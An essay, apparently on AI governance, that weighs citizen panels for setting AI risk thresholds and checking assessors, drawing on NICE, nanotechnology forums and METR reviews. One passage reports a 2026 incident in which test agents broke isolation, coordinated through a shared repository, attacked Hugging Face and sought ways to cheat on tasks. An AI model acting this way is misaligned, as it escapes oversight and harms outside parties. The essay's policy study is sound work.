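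*Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2024) identifies value choices in many parts of the Act that look technical. One is which kind of error to avoid. Doctors usually worry more about missing a disease than about a false alarm, whereas criminal courts worry more about convicting an innocent person, so no single balance between the two errors suits an AI system in both fields. Sample sizes, the intensity of testing and the types of evidence required are also value choices, because they affect how much risk remains. Standards that cover only management processes, like the new European one on quality management, leave all these choices to the companies.

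Orwat and colleagues argue that fundamental rights are not something to trade away by percentages. An error rate of 1% in a system for ranking job applicants, for example, may mean that some people suffer unlawful discrimination. A panel should therefore not be able to vote that discrimination against a small enough minority is acceptable. It has more freedom to set thresholds for risks that fall on everyone than for violations of individual rights.

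Neither paper proposes choosing citizens by lot. Fraser and Bello y Villarino want input from affected groups and guidance from a regulator with political legitimacy. Orwat and colleagues want courts, legislatures and inclusive democratic processes to make the major choices. The argument about inductive risk shows that engineers have no special authority over the threshold, but it doesn't show that a randomly chosen panel has that authority. An opponent of panels could accept the whole argument and conclude that parliament should set the threshold.

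The best reply is that parliaments have already had the chance to make these judgments. European legislators wrote "acceptable" without defining it, and they are unlikely to return every year to set thresholds for job software, power grids and biological weapons. A panel could work at that level of detail. Because its members are unelected, its conclusions would make most sense as advice to a public body that answers to elected politicians.

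### Anthropic's "low" risk

Companies' own safety reports leave a similar gap. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses, among other risks, the danger from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Its section headings grade the risks in words, such as "low" for expected harm from known misalignment and "very unlikely" for unknown severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior generally. The rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings had risen from "very low" to "low" since the previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is.

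In October, three researchers at METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed this part of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

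Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described the result as "relatively lightweight". They wrote it under older terms, before METR gained employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

A lay panel could not have done this review, which mostly concerns the probability *p* and the evidence for it. But even if METR and Anthropic had agreed on an exact probability, someone would still have had to judge whether a risk of that size was worth taking, and for whose benefit.

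Deciding how much evidence is enough also involves inductive risk. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the February report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low but did not think Anthropic had adequately supported that conclusion. How much support a company needs before it may call a risk "very low" depends on what would happen if it were wrong.

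Anthropic also sets the thresholds that others check its models against. In its August report, the company lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its safety policy. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed an early warning threshold. METR can dispute whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the company chooses where to set it, so a panel's advice would be most useful before that choice is made.

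### The NICE Citizens Council

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) tried something close to this for more than a decade. NICE advises the National Health Service on which treatments are worth paying for. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which weight each year of life by how healthy the patient is. Trials can help to estimate how many QALYs a drug adds, but they cannot show whether a year of life for a child should count for more than a year for a pensioner. *The NICE Citizens Council and the role of social value judgements* (Haslam, 2016), a presentation by NICE's chair at the time, made this point under the heading "Science is not enough".

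*NICE*, Atkinson and Sheard's (2025) history of the organization, describes how it set up a 30-member Citizens Council in 2002. Earlier British citizens' juries usually had 12 to 15 members. The planners considered drawing names at random from electoral registers but chose to advertise instead. A contractor then selected members from the applicants to match the population, excluding anyone with a professional stake in health care. Members were paid for their time and served fixed terms, with up to a third retiring at regular intervals. NICE used the contractor partly to keep its own staff at a distance, so that members would not just repeat what NICE wanted to hear.

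NICE asked the Council to consider general moral questions and left decisions about particular drugs to its appraisal committees, which would apply the Council's advice. Peter Littlejohns, one of NICE's directors, told Atkinson and Sheard that it did not want people "second-guessing" these committees, which already had patients on them. The philosopher Norman Daniels, whose work on deliberation had influenced NICE, objected that true deliberation required the public to deal with individual cases too. An AI certifier would face the same choice between asking a panel for general thresholds and asking it about a particular model.

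The Council's first question was what NICE should take into account when making decisions about clinical need. Its members found this so unclear that on the second day of the first meeting they threw out the facilitators and tried to work out among themselves what NICE wanted from them. Later questions were narrower. *Departing from the Threshold* (2008) dealt with when NICE should approve treatments that cost more than its usual limit per QALY, and NICE's *Health Innovation and Value* (2009) dealt with innovation. In one report published by NICE, members also called the standard quality-of-life questionnaire "too blunt" and asked for a review of both it and the QALY. Citizens asked about values may end up questioning whether the experts are measuring the right thing.

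The Council's clearest success was on age. Members heard from speakers on opposing sides, including the health economist Alan Williams, who argued that fairness over whole lifetimes required discriminating against the old. Williams reckoned he convinced about a third of them. Atkinson and Sheard list valuing lives equally at all ages among the principles the Council gave NICE, and NICE's leaders credited the Council with influencing their thinking on age. The Council's reports contributed to a document on social value judgments meant to guide NICE's committees.

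But the Council had little effect on guidance. Tony Culyer, a health economist on NICE's board, recalled that it mainly reassured the board that it had the right approach, and added, "I don't think we ever changed very much". Brian Brown, a plumber who served on the Council from 2002 to 2006, thought NICE was still struggling to decide what to do with the Council's output. Some of that output was too general to help a committee decide on an expensive cancer drug. According to the trade publication PMLive, a later draft report on values listed justice and respect among the priorities for health care, and independence and individual choice among those for social care.

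NICE brought in researchers from the Open University to evaluate the Council by watching its first four meetings and interviewing members. In *Citizens at the Centre*, Davies, Wetherell and Barnett (2006) found that members enjoyed the work and that NICE, unsure at first, learned to use the reports. But the researchers thought that anyone reading the reports for an account of citizens' values, "set out and reconciled through deliberative reasoning", would be disappointed. They even doubted that a jury could find out what NICE wanted to know.

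They also found that the Council's four black and minority ethnic members spoke significantly less than the average member. At one meeting a member complained that people "use" ethnic minorities and disabilities when it suits them, and most of the group clapped loudly. This upset some minority members, and the Council largely avoided discussing it afterwards. Unequal participation is a serious problem for a body that exists to judge values, because the people who speak least may be the ones most exposed to the harm under discussion, as could happen on a panel about facial recognition.

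The Council cost just under £470,000 between 2002 and 2004. Atkinson and Sheard report that it stopped meeting in 2014 without being formally disbanded, and that it disappeared from NICE's website around 2019. Littlejohns thought the number of general issues to explore was limited, while Culyer believed many interesting ones remained. NICE has since returned to a lighter version of the idea with a program called NICE Listens. Under this program, NICE had a research agency run workshops in late 2021 with 28 members of the public on how to weigh health gains against health inequalities.

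For AI certification, the question about age is a better model than the one about clinical need. It presented a conflict between two defensible positions, and NICE could write the answer into its rules. A certifier could likewise ask a panel whether a safeguard against biological misuse should meet a stricter standard than one against fraud, and how many useful answers would be worth giving up to meet that standard. Asking "What makes AI acceptable?" would probably produce another list of virtues.

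### When facts and values mix

An opponent of panels can use Douglas's argument against them. If testing involves value judgments at every step, even in grading a single answer, citizens have no separate set of value questions to take over. A panel would have to either follow the assessors through every technical detail or accept a figure that already reflected the assessors' values.

The US National Research Council's report *Understanding Risk* (1996) recommended going back and forth between analysis and deliberation. An earlier Council report, in 1983, had urged government agencies to keep the scientific assessment of risks distinct from decisions about what to do. In the 1996 approach, officials, scientists and the people affected first discuss what the problem is and which harms matter. Analysts study those harms, the results raise new questions, and the group may then ask for further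 analysis. The report mostly concerned "interested and affected parties", such as residents near a waste site, so it supports public deliberation more than it supports choosing participants by lot. But a widely used AI model affects nearly everyone, and a random sample is one reasonable way to represent them.

This approach requires assessors to point out the choices that could change the decision, but it doesn't require a clean line between facts and values. For example, testers might make 2,000 attempts to get dangerous instructions from a model, with six clear successes and 14 borderline answers. The success rate is 0.3% if the borderline answers don't count and 1% if they do. If the maximum allowed rate is 0.5%, the model passes or fails depending on how those answers are graded, so the panel needs to hear about them. The model would pass either way with a 2% limit, and the panel could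 leave the grading to the testers. Most technical choices probably won't change the decision, which keeps the panel's task manageable.

The harder problem is that assessors can report only the choices they notice and are willing to admit. The pathologists who examined the rat livers may have thought they were just counting tumors. If everyone who tests AI models has learned to grade borderline answers the same way, perhaps none of them will think to mention it, and a panel that relies on their account will set its threshold without knowing which judgments the figures include.

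## The case for panels as a check on experts and assessors

Some supporters of panels want citizens to do more than judge values. They argue that outsiders can expose mistaken assumptions, including factual ones, that a whole profession shares. They also argue that people chosen by lot for a few weeks have less reason to be lenient with the company, because they have no career in AI and no contract with it. If either argument is right, a panel should have some role in reviewing the technical findings too.

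### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

The best-known evidence that outsiders can correct experts is Wynne's 1992 study of Cumbrian farmers, *Misunderstood misunderstanding*. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, heavy rain washed radioactive caesium onto the farmers' hills. In June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep there. It expected the ban to last about three weeks, but the ban became indefinite. According to Silicon Republic's *Little Country, Big Talk*, the government kept the ban in Cumbria while lifting it in other parts of Britain, and the farmers faced ruin. The last restrictions ended in 2012.

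The three-week forecast assumed that the soil would trap the caesium, as clay does. Grass growing in clay takes up little caesium through its roots, and sheep soon excrete what they have already eaten. But the Cumbrian fells are largely acid peat, where caesium stays available to plants, so the sheep kept eating it.

The farmers did not catch this mistake, since keeping sheep had not taught them the chemistry of caesium. It came to light because the readings failed to fall. But the farmers did recognize a badly designed experiment. To test whether spreading a clay mineral on the ground would lock up the caesium, scientists fenced sheep into plots treated with different amounts of the mineral. The farmers warned that hill sheep used to roaming would lose condition in a pen, and that the results would mean little for sheep on the open fell. The scientists went ahead and later abandoned the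 trial. Even *Woolly thinking in the field*, a skeptical review in Times Higher Education that questions Wynne's talk of "social identities", accepts that the scientists had the soil wrong and ignored good advice about the sheep.

The farmers also suspected that some of the contamination came from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear complex where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Officials replied that the mix of two forms of caesium pointed to Chernobyl. Caesium-134 halves about every two years and caesium-137 about every thirty, so old fallout contains almost no caesium-134. According to later measurements, only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl, and the rest came from older sources, including the 1957 fire and weapons tests. The farmers had no way to measure this, but they had lived beside the plant for decades and did not believe the officials' first answer.

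Wynne's main conclusion was that people decide whether to trust scientific advice partly by their relationship with whoever gives it. The officials' misplaced certainty damaged that relationship. Collins and Pinch (2014), in *The science of the lambs*, quote a farmers' union representative: "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!"

### The extended peer community

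At about the same time, the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz developed a general version of the argument. In ordinary research, specialists in a field check one another's work. Funtowicz and Ravetz thought this was not enough when facts are uncertain, values are in dispute, stakes are high and decisions are urgent. In those conditions, they wanted an "extended peer community" to judge the quality of the science. This community would include everyone with a stake in the issue who is willing to discuss it, and its members could bring evidence that journals rarely print, such as local experience, leaked documents and journalists' investigations.

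Frontier AI fits all four conditions fairly well. But people join this community because they have a stake or know something, and a lottery selects for neither. A randomly chosen panel in 1986, for example, would almost certainly have included no hill farmers. If one adult in a thousand has the experience that would expose a particular mistake, a random panel of 100 has about a 9.5% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), and a citizens' jury of 15 has about a 1.5% chance.

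A random panel could have called some of the sheep farmers as witnesses, if it had controlled its witness list and thought to ask. At most, the farmers' case seems to support random panels by showing that they may hear people whom officials ignore. Collins and Evans would say that officials should have consulted the farmers directly.

Wynne (2008) thinks that Collins and Evans, among others, misread the study, and asks whether such disputes are about knowledge and expertise or about "concerns and meanings". On this reading, it also matters who decides what the problem is. This supports random panels somewhat more, because anyone could have asked why an inquiry into radioactive sheep near Sellafield was only about Chernobyl, whereas it takes years on the fells to know how a penned sheep behaves.

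An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 involved a comparable mistake. The company was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents try to exploit flaws in software, and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. But they all installed software from a shared repository that was not designed to keep its users apart. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the repository as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. Many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had tasks that the test's makers had unintentionally made impossible.

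An engineer who had run such a repository might have noticed the gap. A retired teacher with three weekends of briefings could usefully have asked how OpenAI knew the agents were isolated, but would have needed someone else to check the answer.

### Bagg's oversight juries

The argument from independence does not require panel members to have specialist knowledge. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) says that evaluators audit systems "on behalf of the companies that create them". An assessor may hope to work for one of these companies some day, and may lose work from others after upsetting one.

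In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* (first published in 2022), the political theorist Samuel Bagg argues for sortition as a remedy for problems of this kind. He does not think public participation is enough by itself. In a short summary of the article, he calls the record of direct democracy underwhelming and warns that elites can capture a process however many people take part. Most advocates of sortition want randomly chosen citizens to write or pass laws. Bagg thinks this would backfire, because the work is so open-ended that beginners would depend on whoever drafts the options and picks the advisers.

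He would instead give citizens a narrower job on "citizen oversight juries", which the University of Oxford's *Citizen juries for government decisions could curb corruption, new research suggests* describes as a way for ordinary people to check and approve what elected leaders do. Random selection closes some of the unofficial channels through which the wealthy influence policy. Lobbyists can spend years cultivating an official, or hint at a well-paid job, but they cannot do this with future jurors because nobody knows who they will be.

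*Bagg: Citizen oversight juries* (2022), a post on the sortition blog Equality by Lot, calls the proposal elitist because it gives bodies chosen by lot such a strictly limited role. For AI certification, though, the limits are an advantage. A jury asked to design a safety test would depend on experts for nearly everything, but it could learn much of what it needed to decide whether an assessor had been free to report its findings by reading the contract and questioning both sides.

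### The $400,000 investigation

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack is a good test case for this. OpenAI let in two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, for six days in all. METR took no payment, but it accepted free credits for OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. The investigators needed the credits because they had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, adds that the investigators used a model from the same family as the ones in the attack.

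OpenAI also set the dates that the investigators could cover, which excluded earlier incidents during training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The company could redact any non-public information except the broad terms of the engagement. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the published report to 30.

None of this shows that OpenAI bought a lenient report. The findings were embarrassing, and OpenAI twice invited the investigators back. The second time, it gave them a fuller set of transcripts because they had complained of gaps. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions.

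The credits may matter less than a pressure that METR describes in a footnote. Its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and it did not want to discourage them from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident. METR says that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. This fits Bagg's argument well, because a juror who serves only once doesn't need to be invited back.

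But a jury still needs the company to grant it access. If OpenAI disliked the first jury's report, it could refuse access to a second jury, and an organizer who wanted juries to continue would face the same dilemma as METR. The firm that recruits and briefs the jurors may also want its contract renewed. Choosing jurors by lot protects the jurors, but only a legal right of access would stop the company from deciding whether anyone can investigate.

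A jury could more easily review the terms of an investigation after the experts have finished, asking, for example, why the inquiry started on that date and who decided what to redact. Xiyue's proposal that assemblies review whether institutions acted legitimately would cover such questions, which also matter beyond OpenAI. Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva warn in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. Their example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears too narrow to change much of what employers do.

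A government could also make expert assessors more independent by paying them itself, or by collecting a levy from AI companies and assigning an assessor to each, so that no company picked its own. Stan notes that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June. These measures stop companies from hiring their own assessors, but an expert on the public payroll may still hope to join an AI company later. A jury therefore still has an advantage over publicly funded experts, though a much smaller one than it has over an assessor hired by the company.

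### Landemore and Tang's credible witness

The political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, want an assembly to solve a larger problem of trust. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement of AI models and promised evaluators employee-like access. Sam Altman of OpenAI followed within hours. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) argue that the race will go on anyway, because no company or government can be sure its rivals will slow down too.

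They compare this to a stag hunt, a story from Rousseau that game theorists have adopted. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers the stag, and a hunter goes after the hare only when he stops trusting the others.

A hypothetical example shows why trust matters so much. Suppose a company values a shared slowdown at 4 and racing at 3, and gets nothing if it slows down while any rival races. If *q* is the probability that all its rivals hold back, slowing down is worth 4*q*, which beats racing when *q* is above 75%. With four rivals, each independently 90% likely to hold back, *q* is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the company races even though it would prefer a shared slowdown. If its confidence in each rival rises to 95%, *q* becomes about 81%, and the company slows down even though its goals haven't changed.

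Landemore and Tang argue that this confidence requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators inside the companies could provide the verification, but the companies engage them and define the risk thresholds they use, so their reports cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. As the witness, Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both the AI companies and national governments.

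An article published by Democracy Without Borders describes an earlier proposal by Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas for a worldwide citizens' assembly to replace or join the appointed members of OpenAI's board. In August, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* set out a route to a global assembly that would settle principles for AI rather than vouch for a slowdown. AI companies would first use their chatbots to consult the public, producing a draft within months. People would then deliberate online with one another, and finally local and national assemblies would feed into a global one that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts. Landemore suggests that the United Nations convene the last stage, so that the technology companies that start the process do not end up owning it. But an assembly meant to be independent of the companies would be better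 off starting without their help.

An assembly acting as a witness cannot see for itself whether a company is training a larger model than it admits, so it would have to rely on the evaluators. A rival who distrusts the evaluators has little reason to trust citizens who repeat their findings. The assembly would add something if it chose the evaluators, set the thresholds and could order a second inspection, because the company would then no longer control those choices. The US and Chinese governments would still want to know who ran the lottery that selected the other country's members and whether anyone had pressured them. The United States and the Soviet Union handled a similar problem in their 1987 missile treaty by sending their own inspectors to each other's sites.

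The proposal also depends on the race being a stag hunt. If a company valued racing at 5 when its rivals held back, it would race even if certain that they would keep their word, and a witness could not help. Tang seems closer to this view of the race in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (2026), a column from the week before, which argues that under voluntary pledges whoever stops first is overtaken, and that breaking the deadlock takes shared rules, like those the Montreal Protocol set for chemicals that damage the ozone layer. An assembly might make such rules easier to accept, but somebody with legal powers would still have to enforce them.

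### Inherited blind spots

A panel that is independent of AI companies can still get its view of AI from them. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* describes a proposed council of 100 people from across the United States who would choose among "constitutions", documents setting out how AI models should behave. Members would first spend three months learning about AI from materials compiled by government and industry experts. AI companies would also supply some of the constitutions. The council would probably miss anything those experts had overlooked, and its independence would make the result look more trustworthy than it was. The process would be safer if the council could call its own witnesses, including critics of the industry and people with experience of AI failures.

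Honesty also cannot make up for a lack of skill. Suppose an assessor detects 80% of dangerous flaws but plays down a quarter of those it finds to keep on good terms with its clients. It properly reports 60% of the flaws. A panel that reported every flaw it found would still be a poor substitute if it found only 30%. But if the prospect of questioning by a panel led the assessor to play down only one in twenty of its findings, the assessor would properly report 76% of the flaws, even if the panel found none itself.

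## Whether panel members learn the technical material and change their minds

Whether a panel sets thresholds or monitors assessors, its members have to understand what the assessors tell them. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly with panels on nanotechnology, which works with materials thousands of times thinner than a human hair. Nanotechnology is a reasonable comparison for AI evaluation because, when the main panels met in 2005 and 2008, most people knew little about it and there was little evidence about its risks.

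People who cite these panels often confuse three results: that members knew more afterwards, that they changed their opinions, and that they judged technical evidence correctly. Suppose a company reports that 20 rats breathed in a new nanoparticle and none fell ill. A panel member may have learned what a nanoparticle is and become more worried about nanoparticles without seeing how weak this evidence is. By the rule of thumb for tests with no failures, the particle could still make up to about 15% of rats ill. A certifier who wants a panel's view of test results needs members who notice such weaknesses.

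### The National Citizens' Technology Forum

The fullest evidence comes from a forum held in March 2008 at six universities, in Arizona, California, Colorado, Georgia, New Hampshire and Wisconsin. The forum adapted the Danish consensus conference to a much larger country. Its topic was human enhancement, which means using nanotechnology and related fields to give people abilities such as better memory or sharper sight.

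As Hamlett, Cobb and Guston report in *National Citizens’ Technology Forum* (2008), each site advertised for members in newspapers and online rather than choosing them by lot, screened out people with conflicts of interest, and tried to match the local population. Members received $500 each. They were more educated than the country as a whole (31% had been to graduate school, against 9% nationally) and further to the left (9% were Republicans, against 27%).

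Members first read a 61-page background document, which a manager from the Danish Board of Technology and the director of an American nanotechnology project had reviewed for accuracy and balance. Each group then met for a weekend at its own site. Over the next few weeks, the six groups met online for nine two-hour sessions, and in some of these members could type questions to experts. The five experts included a specialist in brain implants, a philosopher and a specialist in medical regulation. Over a second weekend, each group wrote its own report by consensus.

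All six groups doubted that regulation would be effective. Some wanted a new agency and others a stronger Food and Drug Administration. All six also wanted more public information, including more panels like their own. Five asked for fair access to enhancements, careful monitoring with international safety standards, and research funding that put treating disease first. Four wanted ethicists to have a formal role in decisions, and three raised environmental damage. These recommendations are sensible, but a group could have made any of them without interpreting test results, so they are weak evidence of whether members could interpret them.

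The researchers also surveyed members before and after the forum. *Creating informed public opinion* (Cobb 2011) reports that more than 350 people applied. The organizers picked 89, of whom 85 came to the first meeting, and at most 73 answered both surveys. The official report counts 74 participants. The people who skipped the second survey were disproportionately wealthy and highly educated, and nearly all were white, so the remaining sample was somewhat more representative.

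### What members learned

Members answered an average of 3.97 out of six multiple-choice questions correctly before the forum and 5.27 after it. Cobb also calculated a stricter score, which gave two points for a correct answer the member felt very sure of, one for a correct answer held less firmly, nothing for a guess, and minus one for a confident mistake. On this scale, which runs from −6 to +12, the average rose from 3.72 to 8.96. On these six questions, at least, most of the new confidence went to correct answers, whereas Sunstein worries that groups become more confident without becoming more accurate.

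But the questions were easy. They covered, for example, what nanotechnology refers to and what a "transhumanist" is, and members got about two-thirds of them right before they had read anything. Someone with a perfect score can probably follow a briefing, but the survey did not test whether they could find a mistake in it, which takes a different skill.

### How opinions changed

The share of members who were at least somewhat certain that the benefits of enhancement would exceed the risks fell from 82% before the forum to 66% afterwards. At most 73 people answered both surveys, so this was a net change of no more than about a dozen people.

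Members also became more cautious on another question in the same survey, which asked them to weigh the risks against the benefits. Among those who gave an opinion, the share seeing more risk than benefit rose from 13% to 29%, while the share seeing more benefit barely changed, from 51% to 47%. Among all members, the share seeing more benefit doubled, from 23% to 46%, but this is probably because the share who said they had no opinion fell from 55% to 3%.

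The 82% and 66% may exclude undecided members. Hamlett and colleagues appear to have excluded them from a question about insurance, reporting that support for making insurers pay for enhancements fell from 74% to 55%. In Cobb's table, which includes undecided members, support fell only from 40% to 38%, but many undecided members came to think that individuals should pay for their own enhancements.

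By the end, 96% of members believed that most scientists were confident the benefits would exceed the risks, slightly more than at the start. Members' own confidence had fallen, so they did not simply adopt what they took to be the scientists' view. They also distinguished between uses. Support for implants that detect disease early stayed at 89%, while opposition to implants that send information from one person's brain to another's rose from 30% to 51%.

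Cobb found that members' knowledge scores did not explain their opinions or the changes in them, and suggests that the facts tested may have had no logical bearing on those opinions. Some of the change was plainly in members' values, which no laboratory result could show to be mistaken. The share who wanted to avoid technologies that interfere with natural human development rose from 39% to 53%.

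Opinion change is a poor measure of competence. A member may adopt a mistaken view as easily as abandon one, and a member who was right at the start has no reason to change.

### Reading or discussion?

North Carolina State University's press release on the forum, *Study Shows Increased Education on Nanotech, Human Enhancement Increases Public Concerns*, attributed the change to education. The forum could not establish that because it had no comparison group, and Cobb calls its design "quasi-experimental". Members knew the forum was coming and may have discussed the subject with friends. They also answered the same questions twice, and the first round could have prompted them to look up the answers. Surveying some of the 260 or more applicants the organizers turned away would have provided at least a rough comparison.

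Opinion might also have been shifting across the country, though Priest and Greenhalgh (2011), in *Nanotechnology as an experiment in democracy*, give some reason to doubt this. They followed 76 people in South Carolina from summer 2007 to fall 2009, with four surveys and no deliberation. They recruited through churches, business groups, an environmental organization and a day care center, among others. Among the 34 who stayed to the end, none of 22 ratings of benefits, risks and the need for regulation changed by a statistically significant amount. The average risk rating, for example, went from 2.98 to 3.16 on a five-point scale.

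So ordinary news and conversation probably did not cause the changes at the forum, held over the same period. But this comparison is weak. A moderate shift could easily go undetected in a group of 34, and those who stayed were richer and more educated than those who left. Each participant also began with a long interview, which Priest and Greenhalgh think may have settled their views early.

If the forum did cause the changes, the reading, the experts or the discussion could have been responsible. A 2008 national poll, which Priest and Greenhalgh also describe, suggests that information alone can produce much of this kind of change. The polling firm Hart Research Associates asked American adults to weigh nanotechnology's risks and benefits, gave them some information, and asked again in the same survey.

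| View | Poll, before information | Poll, after information | Forum, before | Forum, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 48% | 9% | 55% | 3% |
| More risk than benefit | 6% | 23% | 6% | 28% |
| About equal | 25% | 38% | 16% | 23% |
| More benefit than risk | 20% | 30% | 23% | 46% |

People who took a single survey changed their views in the same directions as people who deliberated for a month. The comparison is loose because the survey asked about nanotechnology in general, while the forum discussed human enhancement and its members had volunteered. Forum members also ended up more favorable than survey respondents. But crediting the forum's results to discussion requires explaining why people who never discussed the subject changed in a similar way.

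PytlikZillig, Hutchens and colleagues (2017), in *Prompting Deliberation about Nanotechnology*, tested whether discussion helps people learn technical material. They ran two studies with students in a university biology course. In the first, 192 students were given about 2,500 words of background to read as homework. In class the following week, the researchers randomly assigned them either to discuss some future uses of nanotechnology in small groups with a moderator or to consider the same uses alone in a quiet room. On questions that students answered both before and after, the average score rose from 45% to 70%. The students who had talked in groups did no better than those who had worked alone.

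Students in the discussion groups felt more engaged and less bored, and across the two studies there was some evidence that discussion helped women's knowledge more than men's. In the first study, students who were told to analyze the reading critically were more bored by it than the others and learned no more from it.

PytlikZillig and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Muhlberger and Weber, who also found that people learned from reading but not significantly more from discussion. In *Stimulating Upstream Engagement*, Xenos, Becker and colleagues tested whether people learn more about nanotechnology when they expect to discuss it, and found no evidence that they do.

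The students' class discussion lasted less than an hour, much less time than a panel would have, and they had no experts to question. Even so, a certifier who only wants to know what informed people think could send a good briefing to several hundred people and then survey them, probably for less than the cost of an assembly. A panel is worth paying for only if it adds something a briefing cannot provide, such as the chance to question witnesses and work out reasons together.

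### Pressure within the group

Before the forum, Hamlett and Cobb had argued in a 2006 article that organizers can prevent discussion from pushing groups to extremes. *Imagining Ordinary Citizens?* (Powell, Colin and colleagues, 2010) summarizes Hamlett and Cobb's advice, which is to recruit a diverse group, expose it to a wide range of arguments, and give the discussion a clear structure. The forum followed most of this advice, although its members leaned heavily to one side politically.

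Cobb then tested whether members had given in to the majority. If they had, each group's average opinion should have moved further toward the side it started on, and opinions within the group should have drawn closer together. On risks and benefits, only the Arizona group's average moved that way, and that change was not statistically significant. Only the Wisconsin group's opinions drew closer together. The Californians started as the least worried group and finished as the most worried, though only three of them had expressed a feeling both times. All six groups began hopeful and ended equally hopeful or slightly more so, which better fits the idea that members gave in to the majority, but these changes were tiny.

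Cobb concludes that social pressure did not cause the changes of opinion, but groups of six to fourteen people are too small to support that conclusion, because only a very large effect would be noticeable. Cobb also points out that members began with little knowledge and few strong opinions, so there may have been no firm majority to give in to, and that the result could be different for a more contentious topic. AI safety in late 2026 may be such a topic, since many people already use AI and have views about it.

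Members' private survey answers are a better reason to doubt that they gave in to the group. After the forum, 81% endorsed almost every major point in their group's report, and only 3% objected to many of them. Members who had signed a report against their own judgment could have said so in the survey without risking the group's disapproval.

### The members' own accounts

Surveys written by the organizers can miss members' complaints. Powell, Delborne and Colin (2011), in *Beyond Engagement Exercises*, instead examined how members described the forum. Most had enjoyed it and did not feel that anyone had dominated, although there were underlying tensions. But a majority strongly criticized the online sessions, which they found chaotic and which did not address some of their key questions.

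This is a serious weakness because members questioned the experts in the online sessions. A panel that cannot get answers from a witness has to rely on its briefing, however well its members have learned it. In the organizers' own survey, the share of members who preferred meeting face to face rose from 33% before the forum to 70% after it.

Members also knew that power in the forum ran from the top down, and their ways of working around this affected the discussion. Most regarded the forum as a research project, so they may have prepared less carefully than people whose answer would decide whether a product went on sale, or they may have felt freer to say what they thought.

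Powell, Colin and colleagues (2010) question how members were selected. The organizers looked for people with no scientific background and no business or campaigning connection to the technologies, and the forum's materials implied that an ideal member would also have no strong opinions about them. The people who came had plenty of relevant experience and opinions. When they changed their minds, they relied as much on their own knowledge and on how people in the forum treated one another as on the experts and the briefing.

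If organizers prefer people with weak opinions, they should expect the surveys to show large changes of opinion afterwards, whatever the quality of the discussion. They may also turn away people whose firm views come from experience with the technology.

### NanoJury UK

NanoJury UK, a citizens' jury held in West Yorkshire over 12 weeks in 2005, gave its members more control over the agenda. According to an account published by IIED, a development research institute, the jurors spent the first six weeks on a subject they chose, young people and exclusion, and heard from youth workers and senior police officers. They spent the other six weeks on nanotechnology, which the organizers had chosen. The sponsors included both the campaign group Greenpeace and a nanotechnology research center at Cambridge.

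openDemocracy quoted Mohammed Alyas, a taxi driver on the jury, as saying, "At first, when people said to us 'nano', it meant nothing." After questioning witnesses, he said, the jurors "unpacked a lot of it".

In September 2005, four jurors each presented a recommendation in London. *Report on the Presentation of the Provisional Recommendations of NanoJury UK* (2005) lists their subjects as health technologies without discrimination, effective communication, technology that brings jobs, and proper regulation of nanoparticles. The jury also wanted better labeling and safety testing. It did not support calls to ban the technology until more was known about possible harms, a position noted with approval in Foresight Institute's *Nanojury UK verdict overall positive*, a summary of press coverage.

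The social scientists Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon considered the jury a successful first step. They thought its balanced recommendations should reassure scientists and businesses that the public would not see only the dangers. But balanced recommendations don't show that the jury understood the evidence. It could have asked for both research and regulation even if it had misunderstood the evidence, and a perfect understanding might have given it good reason to ask for a ban.

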